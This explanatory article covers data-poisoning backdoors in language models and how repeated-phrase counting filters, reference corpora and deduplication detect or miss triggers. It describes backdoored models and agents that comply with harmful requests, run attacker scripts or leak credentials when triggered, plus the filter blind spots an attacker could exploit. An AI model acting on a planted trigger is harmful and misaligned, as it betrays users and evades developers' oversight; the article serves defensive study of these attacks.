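# Filtering backdoor triggers out of training data: repeated-phrase detection and what it misses

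## How a backdoor trigger gets into training data and what traces it leaves

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through its training data and that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger is often a word or phrase. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present, such as classifying a toxic comment as harmless or running a command on the user's computer. To teach the model this connection, the attacker writes or alters some of the training documents, which are called poisoned samples. Anyone who trains a model on text from strangers may be training on poisoned samples. One defence is to search the text for them and delete them before training.

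A backdoored language model has learned what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a "conditional instruction" to behave in a certain way when a certain phrase appears. Unlike a software backdoor, this involves no hidden program. Researchers also call such models "sleeper agents", after experiments in which the AI company Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022) distinguish backdoor attacks from other forms of data poisoning, which aim to make a model perform worse. A backdoor attacker wants the model to work well on ordinary inputs, so that nobody has a reason to inspect it.

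### A nonsense word in 50,000 film reviews

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". The developer gathers 50,000 reviews, 25,000 with each label. An invented word, "plimvar", appears in exactly 100 of them, all labelled "positive". Here "plimvar" is the trigger, the answer "positive" is the target behaviour, and the 100 reviews are the poisoned samples. The poisoning rate, which is the share of all training samples that are poisoned, is 0.2%. If the attack works, the trained model will label even a scathing review "positive" when it contains "plimvar".

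The developer's own training does the attacker's work. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make its total error small. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the total as two sums:

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x^*,\,t)\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f(x^*;\theta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

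In this formula, x is a clean review, y is its label, x* is a review containing the trigger, t is the target label, f is the model's answer, and L measures how wrong that answer is. The left-hand sum covers the 49,900 clean reviews and keeps the model accurate on them. The right-hand sum covers the 100 poisoned reviews and pushes the model towards "positive" wherever "plimvar" occurs. The two sums hardly conflict because "plimvar" never appears in a clean review, so testing accuracy on clean reviews does not reveal the backdoor.

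The attacker could have made the 100 reviews in two ways. One is to insert the word into hostile reviews and switch their labels from negative to positive. A careful reader would notice that those labels are wrong. The other is to insert the word only into reviews that already praised the film, which leaves every label correct. Cheng and colleagues call this a clean-label attack and single it out as insidious. It is probably harder to carry out, because the model can learn to predict "positive" from the praise in the review and so may rely less on the inserted word. Checking labels against the text exposes only the mislabelled version. In both versions, a count of words and labels shows 100 occurrences of the word, all in reviews labelled positive.

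The classic text trigger is a nonsense word, though researchers began with images. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*, where the trigger was a small mark on an image. Dai, Chen and Li applied the idea to text in 2019 by inserting a fixed sentence into a classifier's training samples. Sheng and colleagues report that this attack had a high success rate with a small number of poisoned samples. Kurita, Michel and Neubig used rare nonsense words in 2020, and strings such as "cf" and "mn" became stock examples. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites all three works, along with later attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure or writing style rather than a fixed phrase.

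### Who can write into the corpus

A filter is meant to stop an attacker who can only add or alter training samples, while the developer chooses the model, runs the training and keeps the results. How easily an outsider can tamper with the samples depends on the kind of training data, and a large language model is trained on several kinds in turn.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses enormous quantities of text from the public web, so an attacker need only publish pages and wait for someone to collect them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at a rate of 0.1%, and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it from scratch. They then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents, programs that carry out a user's request by issuing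 commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The largest model issued this command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

In those percentages, Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of the agent's 32 tries produced the command. A poisoning rate of 0.1% came to roughly half a million documents. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. They also added the documents directly to an already cleaned corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have made it through collection and cleaning.

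After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests and good responses. Hu and colleagues treat this stage as out of reach for ordinary web users because developers usually curate such data privately. That is reasonable for a company that writes its own examples, but many developers use public ones. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust, each pairing a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. Attackers can also poison the data indirectly, because some developers record an existing agent at work on live web pages and train a new model on the recordings. If a page contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, its misbehavior becomes a training example for the new model.

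Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked to show which answer a person preferred. Training shifts the model towards the preferred kind of answer. An outsider who supplies some of the comparisons can mark the bad answer as the better one whenever the prompt contains the trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr) studies this kind of poisoning. As with fine-tuning data, a public collection of votes is much easier to infiltrate than a closed team of paid raters.

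*Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), treats these later stages as a supply-chain problem for coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. The researchers warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model that others download) can each lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's computer.

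Filtering data is usually not an option for someone who downloads a checkpoint, because they have no corpus to search. Three of the people who wrote the post also worked on a study of this case, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). *Kerkoporta* assumes an attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the model. The backdoors succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials, but they used a lot of poisoned data. When the researchers varied the amount, the backdoor never succeeded on unfamiliar code repositories until the poisoned samples equalled 25% of the clean ones, and it became reliable only at 50%. They also added one harmless twin for every poisoned sample, so their 50% is a poisoning rate of 25% by the definition above. An outsider would struggle to get that large a share into someone else's dataset, so the 96.2% is poor evidence about the danger from added samples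 alone.

Developers cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor that a filter missed. After planting the backdoor, Syros and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary coding tasks, and its success rate barely changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model. Hu and colleagues also found a stable rate, with 92.0% after clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after two more rounds of clean training.

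### Measuring the attack and the filter

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trained model shows the target behaviour. For the film reviews, a tester would insert "plimvar" into 1,000 negative reviews that were not in the training data and count how many the model classifies as positive. Including positive reviews would inflate the score, because a working model classifies them as positive even without the trigger. Some researchers therefore report a "label flip rate", which counts only inputs from outside the target class.

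When models produce free text or commands, papers measure attack success less uniformly. Hu and colleagues counted one hit in 32 tries as a success, whereas Syros and colleagues counted a trial only if the command ran and had its intended effect, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable. A success rate also needs a baseline for how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, which was at most 0.06% of samples in the pretraining experiment.

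Two further measures of the filter are the miss rate, which is the share of poisoned samples it leaves in, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean samples it removes. Sheng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both call the miss rate the "false acceptance rate" and the false alarm rate the "false rejection rate". FAR in these papers therefore means the miss rate, not the false alarm rate.

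Suppose a filter removes 90 of the 100 poisoned reviews and 499 of the 49,900 clean ones, giving a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Only 90 of the 589 removed reviews, about 15%, are poisoned. Clean reviews outnumber poisoned ones by 499 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate removes more clean reviews than poisoned ones. At the same error rates, the poisoned share of removed reviews falls further as poison gets rarer. The miss rate also doesn't show whether the attack has failed. Ten poisoned reviews remain, and the only way to find out whether ten are enough is to train a model and measure its attack success rate.

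### The traces a phrase filter looks for

An attacker who can only supply text has to use examples to teach the model to connect the trigger with the desired output. A phrase trigger planted this way usually leaves three traces: it repeats, it appears with one output, and it looks odd.

The trigger repeats because a model rarely picks up a lasting habit from one sample. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a finding that about 250 documents can suffice even for a large language model. Although that is a tiny number on the scale of the web, it is a lot for a string that nobody else uses. "Plimvar" occurs in 100 of the developer's reviews and, presumably, nowhere in a reference corpus, a body of text believed clean that shows how often a phrase normally occurs. The comparison matters because honest text also repeats phrases. "Special effects" will turn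 up in thousands of film reviews, and so will any line that a website prints under every page.

The trigger is linked with one output because each poisoned sample in the right-hand sum of the formula pulls the model towards the same target. All 100 reviews with "plimvar" are positive, whereas a word with no bearing on opinion would appear about equally often under each label. In other kinds of data, the output may be a response or a command in fine-tuning examples, the mark for the better answer in preference data, or the text that accompanies the trigger in a web document. Harmless words can also be linked with one output. "Masterpiece" appears mostly in positive reviews, and a model ought to learn that.

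The trigger looks odd because the attacker chooses a rare word. Sheng and colleagues explain that ordinary users will not set off a rare-word backdoor by accident, and that a rare word makes the attack more effective. A word like "plimvar" in the middle of a sentence is also very hard for a language model to predict, and a filter can measure that. But misspellings, foreign names and product codes are hard to predict too.

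An attacker can weaken any of these traces. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger look like any other file paths, and the backdoor worked equally well on paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so no complete path had to recur. They conclude that a filter relying on known signatures or anomalies has little to find in such poison. That seems right for the trigger, but the target behaviour was always the same command with the same web address, and the poisoned documents had to contain it. A search for repeated strings in both inputs and outputs could still find that address, though it would have to distinguish it from the many harmless download links that web pages repeat.

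## Counting repeated words and phrases

Repetition is the easiest trace to search for because it only requires counting. A counting filter tidies the text, splits it into units such as words or phrases, counts the documents that contain each unit, and lists the units with suspiciously high counts. Most listed units will be innocent, and some will be far more frequent than the trigger "Plimvar", which occurs only 100 times. For example, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a public collection of 360 million web documents.

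### Normalising the text

A computer treats "Plimvar", "plimvar" and "plimvar," (with a comma) as three different strings. If the poisoned reviews mix them, the count of 100 splits into three smaller counts, and each may fall below the filter's cut-off. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form before counting.

The simplest version converts the text to lower case and splits it at spaces. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) do only this for a word-counting filter that they test against several kinds of poison. Splitting at spaces leaves punctuation attached to words, so "plimvar" and "plimvar," get separate counts. Matching fails more often for longer phrases, because one stray character anywhere in the phrase is enough to prevent it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a news sentence about moving to California in 1979 that appears in one dataset both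 with and without a comma after the date.

Two phrases can look identical to a reader but be counted as different. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", and a zero-width space is invisible, but either one changes the sequence of characters that the program compares. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a normalisation procedure called NFKC that replaces variants such as full-width letters with the ordinary ones. NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged because replacing them would corrupt Russian text. The filter therefore also needs a table of look-alike letters and a list of invisible characters to remove.

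Normalisation is safest on a copy of the text used only for counting. Persian spelling and many emoji depend on invisible joining characters, so deleting these characters from the training text would damage it. The original spelling is also evidence, because an English word with one Cyrillic letter in the middle is worth checking even if it occurs only a few times. Lower-casing can hide a trigger that is a common word in unusual capitals, because its 100 occurrences, say, are then counted together with thousands of ordinary ones. Counting the original text as well as the normalised copy avoids this but requires a second pass.

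### Choosing the units and counting documents

Counting single words is enough to find "plimvar", but not a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "I watch this 3D movie", a sentence researchers have used as a test trigger in film reviews. Each of those words is common in reviews, but the five together are not. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a count of 5-grams would find this sentence. A ten-word trigger would appear as six overlapping 5-grams with roughly equal counts. A one-word trigger would not stand out among the 5-grams, because its neighbours differ from review to review. The filter therefore has to count n-grams of several lengths.

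In *Using Suffix Arrays to Compute Term Frequency and Document Frequency*, Yamamoto and Church distinguish a phrase's term frequency, its total number of occurrences, from its document frequency, the number of documents that contain it at least once. Suppose ten enthusiastic reviews of a fantasy film mention a dragon called Throndil 100 times between them. "Throndil" then has the same term frequency as the trigger "plimvar", but a document frequency of 10 instead of 100. Document frequency is the better guide because it estimates how many separate samples the model could learn the same connection from.

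The difference between a word's total count and the number of reviews containing it shows how clustered the word is. If 100 occurrences of a word fell at random on 50,000 reviews, they would land in about 99.9 different reviews, by the formula D(1 − e^(−tf/D)), where D is the number of documents and tf the term frequency. "Plimvar", inserted once per review, matches that figure almost exactly, while "Throndil" falls far short of it. Yamamoto and Church use a large shortfall as the mark of a good keyword, since words that matter to a document's subject tend to recur within it. A filter that borrowed such a keyword-extraction tool would rank the dragon's name, "Throndil", above the trigger, "Plimvar".

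### Hash tables for words, suffix arrays for passages

Programs usually count words with a hash table, which stores a number for each word and can look it up in about the same time however many words it holds. The program takes one document at a time, lists its distinct words, and adds one to the entry for each, so each entry ends up as the number of documents that contain the word. Several machines can work on different parts of the corpus and add their tables together at the end.

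Counting long phrases with a hash table can take a lot of memory. Words in a corpus repeat often, but most five-word sequences occur only once, so a table of 5-grams can grow about as large as the corpus. This method also requires choosing in advance which phrase lengths to count.

A suffix array covers every length at once. A suffix, in this sense, is the stretch of text from some position to the end. The program takes the suffixes that start at each word and sorts them alphabetically. If a passage occurs twice, two of the suffixes begin with it, and sorting brings them together. Yamamoto and Church illustrate this with a corpus of six words, "to be or not to be":

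| Place | Suffix | Opening words shared with the next suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 1 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 0 |
| 3 | not to be | 0 |
| 4 | or not to be | 0 |
| 5 | to be | 2 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | – |

To count "to be", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it, at places 5 and 6, and computes 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. To find repeated phrases without knowing them in advance, it scans the right-hand column for numbers that are large enough. In a real corpus, it must also put a marker between documents so that no match runs from the end of one into the start of the next. Lee and colleagues search whole datasets this way. Their array uses 8 bytes per token, and the time to build and scan it grows in proportion to the length of the text.

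A text of N words contains N(N+1)/2 passages, or about 50 trillion for 10 million words, which is too many to get a document count for each one separately. However, many passages must have identical counts. In the table, "to" and "to be" both begin the suffixes at places 5 and 6 and no others, so the program can count them as a single class. Yamamoto and Church prove that there are never more than 2N − 1 classes. The classes are nested, so the program can get a larger class's document count by adding up the counts of the smaller classes within it and subtracting any document that it has counted twice. The running time is proportional to N log N.

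In 1998, Yamamoto and Church sorted the suffixes of 50 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They first tried an ordinary sorting routine and gave up after 50 hours of computing, because the newspaper contained long repeated passages and suffixes that begin with the same long passage are slow to compare. A sorting algorithm designed for suffix arrays finished in two hours. Web text is also full of repeated passages, so the specialised algorithm is the better starting point for filtering it.

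### Selecting candidates by their share of the samples

Once the counts exist, the filter needs a rule for which units to suspect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, propose one as the first half of a defence called Bad Memorization Cleanser. They define the duplication frequency of an element e as

$$Q(e) = \frac{N_e}{|D|}$$

where N_e is the number of samples that contain e and |D| is the number of samples in the dataset. Every element whose duplication frequency exceeds a cut-off, 0.5% by default, becomes a candidate. The second half of the defence tests each candidate on a trained model to see whether it really sets off a backdoor.

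An element can be a word, a longer stretch of text, a sentence structure or a writing style. The program counts words with a hash table and phrases, clauses and sentences with a suffix array. For structure, a parser reduces each sample to its grammatical outline, and the program counts how many samples have the same outline. For style, a classifier assigns each sample to a category, and the program counts the samples in each category. The triggers planted in the experiments included a particular sentence structure and a Bible-like style, which a word count would probably miss. Errors by the parser or classifier cause errors in the last two counts, and if the classifier has no category for a style, samples in that style will be counted under another one.

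Wang and colleagues report how much the cut-off shortens the word list in three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HSOL (offensive and inoffensive tweets), and AG's News.

| Dataset | Distinct words | Candidates at 0.25% | Candidates at 0.5% | Candidates at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 15,104 | 717 | 368 | 190 |
| HSOL | 16,917 | 590 | 302 | 161 |
| AG's News | 167,389 | 1,736 | 842 | 350 |

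SST-2 has 6,920 training samples, and at the default cut-off a word must appear in at least 35 of them to become a candidate. Only 368 words do, or 2.4% of the vocabulary, because most words in any collection of text are rare. The list still includes words like "the" and "is", so the method must test candidates before deleting them. Testing 368 words on a model takes far less time than testing all 15,104.

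These figures are weaker evidence that the cut-off will catch a real trigger. The trigger in that experiment was the string "tq". The results match those that Wang and colleagues list elsewhere for a poisoning rate of 10%, at which "tq" would be in about 692 samples, 20 times as many as the cut-off requires. "Plimvar" is in 0.2% of its 50,000 reviews, so all three cut-offs in the table would miss it. On C4, a 0.5% cut-off would miss anything in fewer than 1.8 million documents, including the wedding sentence. A percentage cut-off requires more samples as the corpus grows, but a backdoor may not need more.

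Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to look for repetition. They prove that, in a simplified case with two labels, an upper limit on the backdoor's error falls as more samples contain the trigger. They conclude that a successful attack must repeat its trigger, but the proof supports only the weaker claim that many copies help to make a backdoor reliable. An upper limit on error cannot show that an attack with few copies will fail, so the claim that repetition is necessary rests on their experiments.

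A more recent paper, *Detection and Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tao and Zheng, 2026), also looks for words that recur in malicious inputs, and combines the search with "semantic clustering" (grouping by meaning) and "recursive optimization". The abstract describes the method as accurate and robust on a dataset of film reviews, but gives no error rates or cut-off. Grouping by meaning could plausibly help with the main weakness of raw counts. A word that recurs because many reviews discuss the same film should be concentrated in one group, while a trigger inserted into unrelated reviews should be spread across many. However, film reviews are short and cover a narrow range of subjects, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on web text.

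### Comparing counts with a reference corpus

A cut-off on raw frequency has to be high, or it lets in thousands of ordinary words. Comparing each word with a reference corpus allows a much lower one, because it takes account of how common the word normally is. The filter that Draganov and colleagues test is a simple example. For each word w, it computes

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{reference}}) + 1/|D_{\text{reference}}|}$$

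where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset. The added term in the denominator stops the program from dividing by zero when a word is missing from the reference. It has the effect of crediting every word with one extra occurrence there, provided that |D_reference| is the size of the reference in words.

Suppose the 50,000 reviews average 200 words each, for a total of 10 million words, and the reference corpus is 10 million words of older, trusted reviews. "Plimvar" occurs 100 times in the new reviews and never in the old ones, so its ratio is 100. If "masterpiece" occurs 4,000 times in each, its ratio is almost exactly 1. If a programmer mistakenly entered the number of reference documents, say 50,000, instead of the number of words, the ratio for "plimvar" would drop to 0.5 and the filter would ignore it.

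For a word that never occurs in the reference, the formula reduces to a frequency cut-off. The word's ratio exceeds a threshold τ exactly when its share of the suspect text exceeds τ/|D_reference|. If τ is 50 in the example above, such a word is flagged after 50 occurrences, whereas the 0.5% rule would flag it only after it appeared in more than 250 reviews. A larger reference corpus lowers the cut-off further and contains more of the rare but legitimate words that would otherwise cause false alarms.

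Draganov and colleagues set the threshold τ by experiment. They use Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and responses, as the reference and Dolly, another public set, to measure false alarms. Starting from τ = 1, they raise τ in steps of 10% until no more than 5% of the Dolly samples contain a word whose ratio reaches it. The filter then deletes every suspect sample that contains a word above the threshold, without testing whether that word affects a model.

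The filter removed every poisoned sample and no clean ones from a known backdoor dataset in which the poisoned samples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". On a separate clean dataset, its false alarm rate was 3.6%. "BadMagick" is about as easy as a trigger can be for a word filter to catch, because it repeats and doesn't appear in ordinary text. The same filter failed against the poison that Draganov and colleagues designed, which has no unusual words.

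This design would cause several problems in other datasets. It counts total occurrences, so a dragon mentioned 100 times across ten reviews scores as high as "plimvar". Replacing f with the share of documents that contain the word would correct this. It scores only single words, so it would miss a phrase like "I watch this 3D movie", in which every word has an unremarkable ratio. Long samples are more likely to be deleted by mistake, because each extra word is another chance to exceed the threshold. The 5% target also holds only for text that differs from Alpaca about as much as Dolly does. Reviews of this year's films contain names that no older reference includes, and the name of a popular new hero with 900 mentions would score far above the trigger.

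Specialised datasets make the choice of reference harder still. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) searched for phrases that are frequent in public sets of exam questions, mathematics problems and database queries but rare in large collections of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, medical literature and programming forums. It found enough to use as triggers in its experiments. One of its medical examples is "presents to the emergency department". A filter that uses general web text as its reference could flag this phrase in a clean set of medical questions. A better-matched reference, such as other medical questions, would remove the false alarm. But if an attacker then chose the phrase as a trigger, its count would look normal, and only its connection with a particular output could reveal it.

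That study also gives a reason to count long passages as well as short ones. Its short medical phrases made poor triggers. The trained model showed the planted behaviour on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger, nearly as often as a model trained to show it unconditionally (32%). Long, structured phrases confined the behaviour to triggered inputs much better, even though some of their parts were fairly common. A filter that counted only those parts might find nothing unusual.

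### Why deduplication leaves triggers in place

Developers already delete a great deal of repeated text before training, but this step, called deduplication, may not remove backdoor triggers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a current version with three stages. The first deletes exact copies of documents, the second deletes near-copies, and the third cuts out boilerplate that recurs across documents. The third stage started with 9.8 billion documents and left 9.7 billion. All three stages look for matching documents or long passages, whereas poisoned samples need to share only a few words.

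Near-copies are usually detected with the Jaccard index, the number of n-grams two documents share divided by the number of different n-grams across both. Take two 1,000-word documents on different subjects, each containing the trigger "I watch this 3D movie". Each has 996 5-grams. If no 5-gram repeats within a document and the documents have only the trigger in common, they share one 5-gram out of 996 + 996 − 1 = 1,991. The index is 1/1,991, or about 0.0005. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), which describes a corpus of medical text, uses a cut-off of 0.85 on 5-grams, far above this index. A one-word trigger such as "plimvar" would give an index of zero, since the words around it differ.

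Lowering the cut-off slightly would make no difference, partly because of how the comparison works. Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program converts each 5-gram in a document to a number and keeps a selection of the smallest numbers as the document's signature. It then splits the signature into groups and compares two documents closely only if at least one whole group matches. Lee and colleagues use 450 groups of 20 numbers. For two documents with a Jaccard index of s, they give the probability of a close comparison as

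$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that the program compares two documents is 99.5% when s is 0.8 and about 0.04% when s is 0.5. For the two documents that share only the trigger, it is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴, so in practice the program will never compare them.

Deduplicating passages comes closer to what a trigger filter does, because it uses the same suffix array. But Lee and colleagues remove a repeated passage only if it is at least 50 tokens long, and a five-word trigger is far shorter. In one dataset of single news sentences, 90% of the samples were shorter than 50 tokens, so this method could not remove them even when they were identical. Lowering the minimum to five words would not solve this, because the program would then delete harmless phrases such as "at the end of the" throughout the corpus.

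Deduplication helps against a careless attacker who publishes the same poisoned page hundreds of times, because it removes most of the copies. It is also useful before counting, because removing copied pages and footers leaves fewer harmless phrases with high counts, while a short trigger in otherwise different documents keeps its count. The filter must then count across the whole corpus. For its last stage, *Olmo 3* divides the documents into 56 parts and searches each one separately, which is good enough for boilerplate that recurs thousands of times. But a trigger in 100 documents would appear in fewer than two documents per part on average, so the repetition would show only after someone added up the counts.

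## How many copies a backdoor needs, and where to set the count threshold

A counting filter will miss working backdoors if its cut-off is above the number of copies an attacker needs, and it will flag too many innocent phrases if the cut-off is far below that number. To choose a cut-off, a developer has to know how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs and whether that number grows with the dataset.

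### The case for heavy repetition

Wang and colleagues, whose filter considers only phrases in more than 0.5% of samples, argue that a backdoor cannot succeed unless many samples share its trigger. In their experiments on SST-2, the set of 6,920 film reviews, they added a nonsense word or a fixed sentence to some reviews and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label reviews as positive or negative. With 1 to 25 poisoned reviews, the attack success rate stayed below 50%. In another experiment with the nonsense word, poisoning 0.85% of the reviews (about 59) gave a success rate of 89%, and poisoning 1% gave 95%.

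More copies clearly helped the attacker. But Wang and colleagues count any success rate below 50% as a failed attack, which is generous to the defender. After their filter cleaned the data in the 0.85% experiment, the trigger still led to the target label about 11% of the time, presumably through the model's ordinary mistakes. A rate of 40% would therefore mean the model had partly learned the backdoor, and that might be enough for someone trying to get abusive comments past a moderation system.

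The paper is also inconsistent about where attacks begin to work. It justifies the 0.5% cut-off by saying that poisoning rates under 1% have low success, but its own run at 0.85% reached 89%. The cut-off still caught that trigger, which had 59 copies, because 0.5% of 6,920 reviews is 35. But by the paper's own standard, the attack starts to succeed somewhere between 25 and 59 copies, so a trigger with 30 copies might both work and escape the filter.

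### What the duplication theorem proves

Wang and colleagues support their claim with a theorem. It concerns the backdoor's error, R, which is the share of all possible triggered inputs on which the model fails to give the attacker's target label. A low R means a strong backdoor. Nobody can measure R on every possible input, but the error on the N_e poisoned training samples, R̂, is easy to measure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by much. For a single fixed model,

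$$P\big[R - \hat{R} \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2N_e\varepsilon^2}$$

Training picks one model out of many, so the proof assumes a finite number of possible models, d, and multiplies the right-hand side by d. Setting the result equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the theorem's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R < \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln d + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

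With 1,000 possible models and a δ of 5%, the square root is 0.45 for 25 copies, 0.22 for 100 and 0.11 for 400, so quadrupling the number of copies halves the margin.

This formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so a hundred copies give the same bound in 50,000 reviews as in 50 billion. Wang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the trigger's share of the samples, but that share rises with the count only while the dataset stays the same size. If the theorem supports any cut-off, it is one on the number of copies, but their filter uses a percentage.

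The bound is only an upper limit, and it is too loose to be useful for a real model. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and if each is a 32-bit number, ln d is about 2.4 billion. With 59 copies, the square root is roughly 4,500, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound would become informative only with more than 1.2 billion copies, yet 59 were enough in the experiment.

### 250 documents in corpora of any size

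Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, directly tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments had let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text, and poisoning a very large model looks impractical. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the amount of clean text.

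They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

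The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is very high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably damaged.

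With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than twenty times smaller.

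The minimum for this backdoor may be well below 250 poisoned documents. In training curves published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after about 150 to 250. No run used a total between 100 and 250, so the experiments do not show whether 150 would be enough.

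In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of samples from which a model learns in one step. The researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this.

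### Fine-tuning

The count also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For that model, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where β is the number of poisoned samples and n is the size of the dataset:

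$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The weak effect of dataset size is easier to trust because it also appears in the raw results.

The developer's settings can matter more than the size of the data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed to exceed 80% attack success fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned samples came first and 100,000 clean samples followed, the backdoor in Llama almost disappeared. An attacker who contributes to a public dataset usually can't control the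 learning rate or the data order.

More complicated behaviours seem to need more samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times to leak its user's credentials. They too found that the number of poisoned samples determined whether the backdoor took hold. In these runs, the backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned samples to reach their standard of 90% success, even when 750 made up almost half of the data.

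### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In a small simulation, they fine-tuned the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero. However, these examples directly oppose the target behaviour. A developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot choose examples this way, so ordinary post-training might work much less well.

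Hu and colleagues tested a full sequence of clean post-training: fine-tuning on example tasks, training on preference data, and practice on automatically scored command-line tasks. The file-path trigger's success rate was 92.7% counted per 32 tries and 50.9% counted per single try. For the rare-character trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works can make a weak backdoor look strong. If a model issued the command on 5% of tries, and the tries were independent, it would do so at least once on 81% of prompts (1 − 0.95³²). Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is a fair way to judge danger to users, but a poor basis for comparison with the results of Souly and colleagues, who did not give their models 32 tries.

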